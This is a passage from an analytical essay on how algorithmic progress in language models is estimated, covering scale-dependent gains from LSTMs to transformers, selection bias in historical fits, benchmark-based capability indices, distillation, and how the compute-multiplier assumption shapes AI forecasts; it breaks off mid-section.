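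The LSTMs also had unusually few parameters in the recurrent layer, the part that matters most. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table that assigns a vector to each token takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving only about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. In a large LSTM, most parameters would be in the recurrent layers, and the loss might not fall at the same rate. Small models with a large share of their parameters in the token table also contributed to the error in Kaplan's rule.

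Tuning is a further problem because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM's settings from a 2017 study, but found that dropout was harmful with so much training text. Removing it lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried two layers instead of one, which gave higher losses and a lower exponent. Other settings may still hold the LSTM back. For instance, its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformers learned from sequences of 128.

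A much smaller improvement than the one from removing dropout would greatly change the result. If better tuning lowered the LSTM's loss at 10^17 operations by 0.04 nats (less than 1 percent) and left its loss at 10^16 unchanged, its exponent would rise from 0.067 to about 0.0735, and the total would fall from 3,360 to about 500. If tuning helped equally at every scale, the exponent would stay about the same and the total would change far less.

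A total of 500 is near the lower end of the range from Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test, which was 485 to 35,860 with the LSTM's loss at 10^16 operations held fixed (and 17 to 2.16 million with its coefficient fixed instead). With that loss fixed, the statistical error in the LSTM's exponent, ±0.001, would alone give a range of only about 2,500 to 4,600. The main uncertainty is therefore whether these small LSTMs represent what a large, well-tuned one could do.

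The scale-dependent share is more stable than the total, remaining above half of the logarithmic gain in every version of the sensitivity test. Changing the assumed floor to values between 1.6 and 2.2 mattered much less than changing the exponents. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the gain is therefore better supported than any particular total, though both rely on the same small experiments.

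Training a larger LSTM would be a much better test and would take only modest compute. At 10^20 operations, the published curve predicts a loss of about 3.71, while an exponent of 0.0735 predicts about 3.61. A carefully tuned run at that scale could distinguish the two, and it would cut the extrapolation to 2023 compute budgets from five orders of magnitude to about two.

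## What goes wrong when the multiplier depends only on the date

Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to a decade of language models and assumed that the multipliers grew at a constant yearly rate. Two models published in the same month therefore had the same multipliers, whoever trained them. This assumption understates progress if developers with better methods also tend to use more data or compute than their rivals, and overstates it if they tend to use less. A single improvement whose benefit grows with scale can also look like a steady series of inventions, because training runs grew over the same years. The measured rate of progress then depends on which old method researchers use for comparison.

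### How much developers differ

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It relates scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to training compute, with a separate constant for each of three periods and for each major developer, and converts these constants into multipliers on compute.

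By the last period, progress shared by all developers was equivalent to having 7.5 times as much compute. The gaps between developers were larger, with the most efficient getting as much from their compute as small developers would have got from about 60 times more. Models from the same developer also varied widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

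The shared progress also came in one step rather than as a smooth trend, since the estimated factor was already 7.8 in the middle period. Among the major developers alone, the total was only about 2.2, with a wide margin of error.

These figures probably exaggerate the differences in training methods, because the scores also reflect fine-tuning and some small models learn from the outputs of larger ones. Epoch AI points out that researchers usually count only the small model's compute, which makes its training look more efficient than it was. But even much smaller gaps would contradict the assumption that everyone has the same multiplier at a given date.

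### Selection bias

Differences between developers add only noise if they are unrelated to how much data and compute each developer uses. Whitfill argues they probably are related, because labs learn how good their algorithms are from small experiments before deciding how far to scale up.

Whitfill's model adds a term, ε, for how far a developer's data multiplier lies above or below the average for its date. To keep the algebra simple, it leaves out the parameter term and the loss floor:

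ln L = ln B − β·ln D − β·g·t − β·ε.

Here g is the true yearly increase in the logarithm of the data multiplier, and t is the date in years. Researchers can observe L, D and t but not ε, so they leave ε out when they fit the equation.

Suppose that, among developers publishing at the same date, one with 1 percent more data than its peers tends to have a multiplier ρ percent higher. Loss then falls faster with D than data alone would make it fall, and the fitted exponent comes out as β(1 + ρ) instead of β. The average fall in loss over time is still β(g + c) per year, where c is the growth rate of datasets. The fit has to reproduce that fall with the wrong exponent, so the estimated rate of progress, ĝ, satisfies

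β(1 + ρ)(ĝ + c) = β(g + c),

which gives

ĝ = (g − ρc)/(1 + ρ).

The limits in Whitfill's appendix lead to the same formula. If ρ is positive, researchers attribute to data some of the gains that came from algorithms, and so underestimate algorithmic progress. If ρ is negative (but above −1), they overestimate it.

The same algebra works for compute if reducible loss follows a power law in effective compute. The table gives a hypothetical example, not taken from Whitfill, where algorithms truly improve 3-fold a year and compute grows 4-fold a year.

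| ρ | Efficiency of a lab with ten times its peers' compute, relative to theirs | Estimated progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.3-fold |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 2.0-fold |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0-fold |
| −0.2 | 0.63 | 5.6-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.32 | 36-fold |

Even a weak relationship between efficiency and compute biases the estimate substantially. When ρ is 0.2, a lab with ten times its peers' compute is only 1.6 times as efficient, yet the estimate falls from 3.0 to 2.0. Because compute grows quickly, a small error in its exponent shifts a lot of credit between compute and algorithms.

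Whitfill ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection, setting β to 0.37 and the true growth rate to 45 percent a year. The average estimate of that rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact values too seriously, because they depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

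The sign of ρ is uncertain. Whitfill suggests it could be positive because firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms. It could be negative because a firm with better algorithms can release the leading model with less data than its competitors. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of larger models were somewhat less compute-efficient, which would suggest a negative ρ, but the relationship was not statistically significant. The residuals from a fitted regression cannot be used to determine the sign, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with data and compute whatever the true value of ρ.

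Economists call this problem transmission bias. Gandhi, Navarro and Rivers trace it to a 1944 paper by Marschak and Andrews on production functions, which relate a firm's output to its inputs. A firm that knows it is productive chooses its inputs accordingly, so a simple regression mixes the effect of productivity with the effect of the inputs.

### Could progress have been nine times slower?

In Epoch AI's essay on the study, the study's first author accepts that equal software quality across labs is "clearly false" and reports Whitfill's argument that growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. At that rate, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and the 22,000-fold total would fall to its ninth root, or about 3.

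The factor of nine is the data exponent found in controlled experiments, 0.37, divided by the historical estimate, 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is a yearly term divided by the data exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

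Whitfill's model implies that selection cannot explain the whole difference. Dividing by nine corrects the exponent but not the yearly term, which selection also biases. A fuller correction requires c, the growth rate of datasets. The two simulation results imply that c was about 0.95, or 2.6-fold a year, in Ho and colleagues' collection. Their March 2024 fit gives an estimated rate, ĝ, of 0.90 for effective data.

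For selection alone to turn an exponent of 0.37 into 0.04, ρ would have to be −0.89. Rearranging the formula then gives

g = (1 + ρ)(ĝ + c) − c = 0.11 × 1.85 − 0.95 = −0.75.

If selection alone explained the gap between an exponent of 0.37 and the estimate of 0.04, data efficiency would have halved every 11 months, which is not credible. If there was any progress, selection could have produced that estimate only from a true exponent below about 0.08. Most of the gap must therefore have other causes, such as the missing loss floor.

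Progress could still have been nine times slower than estimated, because a ρ of about −0.43 would cause an error that large. But nobody has measured ρ, and the difference between the exponents is not good evidence for this value. The calculation also uses Whitfill's simplified model, which leaves out parameters and the floor.

### Mistaking larger training runs for new ideas

Even if every developer had the same algorithms, a trend over time could be misleading. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that developers introduced new algorithms and scaled up their models over the same years, which makes the two contributions hard to separate.

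Suppose that reducible loss depends on compute and date:

ln(reducible loss) = constant − a·ln C − s·t.

If the budgets of frontier models grow at a steady rate c, the left side falls by a·c + s each year. Data on frontier models alone can determine only this sum, so a large exponent with no algorithmic progress fits the data exactly as well as a small exponent with rapid progress.

For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, so c is 1.41. Suppose every frontier model is a modern transformer with their compute exponent of 0.093, and nobody improves the algorithm. The logarithm of reducible loss then falls by 0.131 a year. An analyst who used the LSTM's exponent of 0.067 would attribute only 0.094 of this fall to larger budgets and the remaining 0.037 to better algorithms. Dividing 0.037 by 0.067 gives an apparent algorithmic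 growth rate of 0.55, or 73 percent a year.

When compute grows exponentially over time, a gain that grows as a power of compute also grows exponentially over time. Ho and colleagues gave their multipliers this same form, so a smooth trend does not show that inventions arrived smoothly.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and about 1,300-fold at 2023 budgets, if developers split compute well between parameters and data. By these estimates, a lab that switched to transformers in 2017 and then only increased its budget would have appeared to improve its algorithms another 17-fold by 2023, or 60 percent a year.

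Forethought compares progress at growing and constant compute budgets, using an earlier version of these results. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold if budgets grew as they did historically, but 155-fold if they stayed at 10^18 operations. These gains correspond to doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the single switch to transformers, so the 13-month figure doesn't describe a steady rate. Starting the period after that switch would make the doubling time much longer.

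*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* goes too far in concluding that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. Their dataset also includes small models from recent years, which can help separate the two explanations. A small 2023 model should clearly beat an equally small 2018 model if algorithms improved steadily, but should perform about as well if the transformer's advantage simply grew with scale.

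However, the separation is incomplete because the main fit used the same exponents for LSTMs and transformers. Transformers became common as budgets grew, so the yearly terms could have absorbed some of their growing advantage. Newer datasets do not necessarily solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from test scores, could not analyse scale dependence because its starting models did not span several orders of magnitude in compute.

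### The same problem in the study of costs

Researchers who study manufacturing costs have long faced a similar problem in separating the effect of time from the effect of experience. Under Moore's law, costs fall with time, while under Wright's law they fall with experience, measured by the total number of units produced so far. Sahal showed in 1979 that the two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that experience is hard to distinguish from a time trend even when yearly production fluctuates, because a cumulative total smooths out the fluctuations. Wright's law can forecast better than Moore's law only if the growth of experience varies a lot.

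Abrupt changes in military production during the Second World War provided a useful test of whether costs fall with experience or with time. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites a study of military goods in which experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Growth theorists face the same difficulty with whole economies. According to *Technical Progress and Economies of Scale* (Sato and Ramachandran, 2014), they disagree about whether to treat rising productivity as technological change or as an effect of scale.

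A pause in the growth of training compute would be a comparable test for language models. Epoch AI's essay reports that capabilities improved over the year before its publication without much growth in training compute. A fixed algorithm whose advantage depends on scale cannot explain that improvement, and the essay describes better data as the more likely cause. But the comparison covers capabilities after all stages of training, so it is weak evidence of how pretraining loss would have changed.

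### The choice of reference algorithm

A compute-equivalent gain compares a new method with an old one. If all gains were the same at every scale, the choice of old method would affect the size of the gain but not its growth rate. Suppose transformers are 10 times as efficient as LSTMs at every scale, and this year's best recipe is 20 times as efficient as LSTMs. Its gain is 20 against LSTMs and 2 against transformers. If next year's recipe is 50 percent more efficient, the gains rise to 30 and 3, so progress is 50 percent by either measure.

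With scale-dependent gains, the growth rates no longer agree. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same algorithm with ever larger budgets. They assume that a mixture of experts is always twice as efficient as a dense transformer. If f(C) is the dense transformer's gain over an LSTM at budget C, then the mixture's gain over the LSTM is

2·f(C).

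This gain grows by about 63 percent a year, because f rises with C and budgets rise each year. Measured against the dense transformer, f cancels and the gain stays at 2. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference, even when the models are the same.

Growth measured against dense transformers is zero only if the mixture's advantage is constant. Forethought cites estimates in which that advantage also increases with compute, which would make this growth positive. The growth rate would still differ between the two references, so the general problem would remain.

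Gundlach and colleagues emphasise that this is a measurement problem, separate from whether progress will continue. Researchers could keep reporting exponential gains over LSTMs for years without anyone finding a better algorithm than the one already in use. Such a figure is of little use to a developer choosing its next training recipe, because the developer would compare that recipe with last year's transformer rather than an LSTM.

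Comparing each recipe with the previous year's at the current budget avoids this. For the lab that switched to transformers in 2017, the yearly comparison would show a 77-fold gain that year and none afterwards. The product of the yearly gains would still be only 77, while a direct comparison with an LSTM gives about 1,300 by 2023. The two calculations measure different things, because the direct comparison also includes the LSTM's growing disadvantage after 2017.

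### Experiments that could separate the causes

An experimenter who trains both old and new recipes can choose the compute budget for each, so the budgets no longer depend on a developer's skill. Training each recipe at several scales shows whether the gain changes with compute, and lets any recipe serve as the reference. Historical records can't provide these comparisons. Epoch AI notes in its essay that they don't show what would have happened if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with ten times the compute and the techniques of the time.

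Ho and colleagues describe a similar experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Researchers ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, which suggests that software and hardware contributed about equally.

For language models, Patel and Han came closest to this design by training models with recipes and corpora from 2019 to 2025 at five budgets. Their combined gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below the 3-fold usually quoted from Ho and colleagues, but the difference does not measure the bias in the historical estimate. The experiment leaves out the gains from the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues consider most dependent on scale. It began with GPT-2, so it excludes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. It also found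 the best split between parameters and tokens for every recipe, which removes the gain from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' rule.

The experiment's largest budget was also about a thousandth of what a typical notable model used in 2023. Repeating the experiment at that scale would cost far more, partly because each recipe needs its own tuning. Tuning can also distort the comparison between old and new recipes. An old recipe with today's best settings may perform much better than anything its original developers could have trained, while poor settings would exaggerate later progress.

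### Better use of existing records

Researchers can reduce selection bias in historical data by giving each developer its own constant, as Mertens and colleagues did. The constant accounts for lasting differences between developers, but it does not help if a developer improves its methods just as it buys more chips, or uses its most efficient recipe for its smallest models. The 41-fold spread among models from the same developer is wide enough to allow such patterns. Gandhi and colleagues report that constants for each firm have also proved problematic in economics.

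Whitfill suggests looking for an instrument, meaning something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. A late delivery of chips could affect both, because a lab short of chips might work harder on efficiency or have less compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Either effect would invalidate the comparison. Economists have also had difficulty using input prices as instruments.

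### Comparisons inside AI companies

Developers have the best data, because they test new recipes against their current ones before large training runs. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described the gains from new recipes as "compute multipliers". In a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that frontier companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes medium ones of about 2, and occasionally very large ones of about 10. He guessed that the total gain was around 4-fold a year, compared with 1.68-fold in an estimate from 2020.

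Internal tests avoid selection bias between companies because each company compares recipes on its own systems, but the results may still depend on scale. Epoch AI's essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Companies can filter these out with larger tests, but outsiders rarely see the results, and Amodei does not state a reference recipe or a budget for his estimate.

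Combining a company's internal multiplier with an outside estimate of its compute may also count some gains twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 percent of their maximum speed during training. The company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers the figure to 40 percent until its engineers restore it to 60 percent. The company could call this a multiplier of 1.5, but an outsider who estimates its compute from the number of chips and a typical speed has already included that gain. Multiplying that estimate by 1.5 would overstate the growth of effective compute by half.

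## The same assumption when progress is measured by benchmark scores

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress mostly use benchmark scores instead of pretraining loss, and they range from less than 3-fold to several hundred-fold a year. To turn scores into a rate, researchers usually assume that better algorithms multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale, as Ho and colleagues did when they estimated a halving time of 8.4 months from loss. Under this assumption, the estimated rate depends mainly on how steeply scores rise with compute, which researchers have measured on only a few families of models. Some of the highest estimates instead measure how soon cheaper models match an earlier leading model, and they leave out much of the compute that the cheaper models rely on.

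### From loss to a capability index

Pretraining loss leaves out much of the work that now goes into a model. After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, which is called post-training. Reasoning models also generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Both can greatly raise benchmark scores without lowering pretraining loss. Small models can also improve by training on the outputs of larger ones, which is called distillation. Losses are also not comparable when developers measure them on different text.

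A single benchmark can't replace loss for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines many benchmarks into one index. It models a score as

score = σ(w·(I − H)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x),

where I is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and w sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks share many models, the fit can compare two models that never took the same test.

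The index has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models have improved by about 0.55 a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive, uses the same approach with a different scale.

Differences between skills are inevitably lost in a single score. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. A rate of progress based on such an index therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks.

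### Capability as a straight line in compute

The index uses no information about compute or dates. To estimate algorithmic progress, the researchers add a second equation, in which C is training compute:

I = k·ln C + b.

The slope k is the gain in capability from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and the intercept b represents the quality of the algorithms and data. Progress raises b and leaves k alone. The equation can also be written as

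I = k·ln(e^(b/k)·C),

which shows that e^(b/k) is a multiplier on compute. If b rises by Δb, the old method needs e^(Δb/k) times as much compute to match the new one, whatever C is. This is the same parallel shift that a constant multiplier produces in a scaling law.

The researchers estimated the slope k within families of models that share a training recipe, so that differences within a family come mostly from compute. They had enough data for three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Using that value, they found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which implies a gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year. Including confidence intervals, the estimates from individual families ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50 a year.

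Some simple arithmetic shows why the range is so wide. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grows 4.5-fold, compute contributes k·ln 4.5 to the yearly rise of 0.55 in capability, and algorithms must contribute the rest. The gain is then

e^((0.55 − k·ln 4.5)/k) = e^(0.55/k)/4.5.

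The table compares this formula with the published estimates.

| Source of the slope | k | Published gain per year | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 | 22 |
| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 6 | 5.9 |
| One line through all models | 0.22 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Regression on compute and date together | 0.123 (implied) | 20 | 19 |

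The formula closely reproduces every estimate from k alone, so the estimates differ almost entirely because the methods use different slopes. A smaller k attributes more of the 0.55 to algorithms, and it also increases the extra compute needed to match each part of that remainder.

None of the slopes is clearly right. The researchers distrusted the low value for LLaMA 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. A single line through all models is too steep, because models with more compute also tend to have better algorithms. The regression on compute and date is meant to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, but compute rose as algorithms improved over the period.

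### What a change in slope would do

Better algorithms might also raise k. Suppose an old method has slope k1, a new one has slope k2, and the two perform equally well at a budget of C0. If the new method has a budget of C, the compute-equivalent gain is

(C/C0)^(k2/k1 − 1),

and the gain in capability at fixed compute is

(k2 − k1)·ln(C/C0).

If k2 is larger than k1, the compute multiplier and the capability gain both grow with compute, as they do with a higher scaling exponent. For example, suppose k1 is 0.16, k2 is 0.20 and C0 is 10^21 operations. At 10^23 operations, the new method matches the old one run with 3.2 times the compute, and it raises capability by 0.18 points. At 10^25, it matches the old one run with 10 times the compute, and it raises capability by 0.37 points, or about eight months of progress at the frontier.

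Changing the units of the index doesn't affect the gain in compute, because that gain is a horizontal distance and the change stretches only the vertical capability axis. It does affect the gain in capability, so a statement such as "algorithms add 0.3 points a year" has meaning only on this scale.

As with loss, a wrong slope can make growth in compute look like algorithmic progress. If every developer used one fixed recipe with a slope of 0.20, assuming a slope of 0.168 would give an estimate of 1.33-fold algorithmic progress a year.

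The researchers had too little data to test whether progress changes k. They grouped models with similar training compute and measured how fast the best capability rose in each group. If k were rising, progress would be faster in the groups with more compute. The measured rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 points a year, with no clear trend as compute increased from 10^23 to 10^26.6 operations. If k rose by 0.01 a year, the rates at the two ends of that compute range would differ by only 0.08 points a year, too little to detect in such noisy data. Yet after five years, that rise would make the gain about 12 times as large for the biggest models as for the smallest.

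The slopes of individual families are also inconclusive. Including distilled models let the researchers add a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, which has a slope of 0.15. The two newer families, Qwen 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, have lower slopes than the two older ones, which is weak evidence against a steady rise in slope. But all four families consist of modern transformers, so comparing them could not reveal a change like the one Gundlach and colleagues found between LSTMs and transformers.

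### A check from individual models

The researchers also tried to measure progress without assuming a slope. They divided capability into bands 0.3 points wide, found the first model in each band, and traced how much compute later models in the band used. The compute required fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. At fixed compute, capability rose by a median of 0.4 points a year, equivalent to about an 11-fold yearly reduction in compute if k is 0.168.

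These medians agree fairly well with the main estimate of 6, but the check is not fully independent of the slope. With k at 0.168, a model at the bottom of a band needs a sixth of the compute of a model at the top, even with the same algorithms. If the first model in a band is near the top and a later model that uses less compute is near the bottom, much of the apparent progress comes from the later model being less capable. The researchers considered this method less reliable than their main one.

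They also tested whether developers had inflated the index by training for particular benchmarks. Measured capabilities were 0.12 points higher on benchmarks that leading labs report than on others, a gap equal to about a fifth of a year of frontier progress. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Where the estimates stood in 2026

The estimates in Epoch AI's February 2026 survey range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. All of them come from records of existing models, and they share a lack of reliable figures for training compute, few benchmarks that last, and almost no data on post-training. The author's best guess for all training is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, and is a personal judgement rather than a figure calculated from a formula.

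The case for progress of at least several-fold a year is stronger than the case for any exact rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. But comparisons over short periods can imply absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Differences between the two developers explain the fivefold gap much better than a month of progress does.

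Later reviews in 2026 did not narrow the range much. In September, Cunningham and colleagues listed the estimates from Ho and colleagues and from Epoch AI alongside one of 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training. They noted that public figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024. In October, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combined four estimates into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. That rate is lower partly because it is meant to describe the compute needed to run models rather than train them. The main estimate behind it tracks the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science.

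### Catching up is different from moving the frontier

The highest published rates are mostly for catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) distinguishes this from frontier progress, the amount by which better algorithms raise the best capability for a given path of compute over time. Researchers can measure catch-up directly from release dates, scores and training compute. To measure frontier progress, they have to estimate how older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone used with them.

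Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of score thresholds, Scher found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed to reach a threshold fell by a median of 16-fold a year, or 57-fold when averaged with subjective weights. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

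Estimates for individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a threshold that Grok 3 passed first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about a week later with much less compute. Without Grok 3, the rate for that threshold is still over 3,000-fold. A critic argued that such erratic results show the method is unreliable. Scher replied that the overall result doesn't depend on any single model, and that excluding both Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average only from 57 to 44 and leaves the median at 16.

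Two features of the method probably push the rates up. It selects the lowest compute figure at each date, so underestimates of compute set the trend. An early version gave a rate of about 200-fold because of such errors. The data also lack weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 appears to be the first to pass the four lowest thresholds, even though models trained with less compute had probably passed some of them already.

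Catch-up can nevertheless be fast. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B after about seven and a half months, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year.

If progress were a single multiplier that applied at every scale, catch-up and frontier progress would both have a rate of e^(Δb/k). If the slope k were rising instead, catch-up would be slower, because it happens at lower compute, where the gains would be smaller. Evidence that catch-up is faster therefore doesn't support a steeper slope. It suggests that later models benefit from something not counted in their training compute. Distillation is the obvious candidate, though followers also learn from published methods and from knowing that a result is possible.

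### What training compute leaves out

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, and took 3 percent as much compute to train. For a developer who already has access to BERT, only the student's compute counts, and the gain is about 33. A developer starting from nothing also has to train BERT, which makes the gain slightly less than 1.

Distillation also violates the assumption that a compute gain applies at every scale. If the largest existing model used 10^25 operations, distillation may let a developer match it with far fewer, but, as Epoch AI points out, it does not let the developer spend 10^25 operations and get a better model than the existing one. Multiplying the compute of frontier models by a gain measured on distilled models would therefore overstate the frontier models' effective compute.

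*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excluded known distilled models from its main estimate for this reason, but it may have missed some because developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Including the known distilled models changed the estimate only from about 6-fold to about 5-fold. Scher sees no principled reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them is reasonable for predicting how soon others can copy a capability, but not for predicting how fast the best models will improve.

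Public compute figures usually cover only pretraining, and leaving out post-training causes a similar error. Scher believes that post-training used less than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for most of the models in the analysis, with Grok 4 as one exception. The omission would not affect the estimated rate of progress if this ratio stayed constant, but it inflates the estimate when the ratio grows. If post-training compute rose from 10 percent of pretraining compute to 100 percent in one year, leaving it out would inflate that year's gain by a factor of 1.8. This is a concern for recent models. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, it concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

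Reasoning also shifts some computation from training to use. On the index in Scher's analysis, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 points when it reasons before answering and 41 when it does not. A measure based on training compute credits the extra nine points to better algorithms, although they require more computation for every answer. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models had a gain equivalent to a roughly 10-fold increase in training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But this gain depends on how long the model reasons, so a single multiplier on training compute describes it only for a specified amount of computation per answer.

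The newer Qwen model took about a tenth as much compute to train as the older one, but it costs more to run on the same benchmarks because it writes many more tokens at a similar price per token. Scher argues that running costs matter little for dangerous uses, where a single success may be cheap, and cites a study in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. For ordinary commercial work, the cost of each answer can matter as much as the cost of training.

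Algorithmic progress in running costs is separate from progress in training, though the two are easy to confuse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate of about 3-fold a year for running costs, based on the prices of open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. The usual estimate for pretraining is also about 3-fold a year. The essay attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. One reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time improvement. The author replied that the gains continue as teachers improve. For example, a 40-billion-parameter model distilled from a newer teacher might match a 100-billion-parameter model distilled from an older one.

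## What the multiplier assumption does to AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress multiply algorithmic efficiency by physical compute and predict capabilities from the product. In such a forecast, better algorithms can keep capabilities rising quickly even after training runs stop growing. If algorithms need larger training runs to deliver their gains, as the comparison of LSTMs with transformers suggests, a halt in compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers disagree about how much it would slow, and their answers affect predictions of how fast AI could improve itself and how well limits on training compute would work.

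### Where the product enters

Effective compute is the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, which can grow at different rates. If physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. At these rates, a milestone that a forecaster expects at a million times today's effective compute is 5.3 years away. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept their pace, it would be 12.6 years away. But Cunningham and colleagues read the LSTM experiments as implying algorithmic progress of only about 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, with physical compute still fixed, the milestone would be 34 years away.

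Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, was an early forecast built on this product. Davidson's best guess is that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. The model multiplies the compute of the largest training run by the improvement in software since 2020, and as the result approaches 10^36, AI can do a larger share of tasks. The model multiplies the compute available for running AI systems by the same factor, so better algorithms also supply more AI workers. Some of those workers do AI research, which improves the software further.

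GATE, a 2025 model of the whole economy by Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, includes effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency. Investment pays for chips and for research that improves hardware and software. The effective compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do, and the effective compute used to run AI determines how much of that work it does. The extra output then funds more investment.

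*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, adds the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency, which is equivalent to multiplying the two quantities. As AI takes over research at a fictional company, a "progress multiplier" speeds up only the algorithmic part. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, a progress multiplier of 10 makes them improve 3^10-fold, or about 59,000-fold, whatever the size of the training runs. The scenario moves from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, far too short a time for training runs to grow by a comparable factor. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75 percent. They also expected slower growth in training compute to reduce the pace.

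All three forecasts assume that better algorithms can replace compute without limit. Under this assumption, a model that would take 10^36 operations to train with 2020 algorithms could instead take 10^30 operations with algorithms a million times better, or 10^26 operations with algorithms ten billion times better. A forecaster can cap how good algorithms will ever get, but the same cap then applies to small and large training runs.

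The product also implies that enough compute can replace better algorithms. In a forum comment on the 2023 report, Kannegieter doubts its premise that "2020-era algorithms are powerful enough to reach AGI, if only provided enough compute" and thinks AGI may still need a major breakthrough or two.

### Algorithms that run out of compute

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with two simple formulas. Let T be training compute and A be algorithmic efficiency (not the coefficient A in the scaling law). The usual formula is

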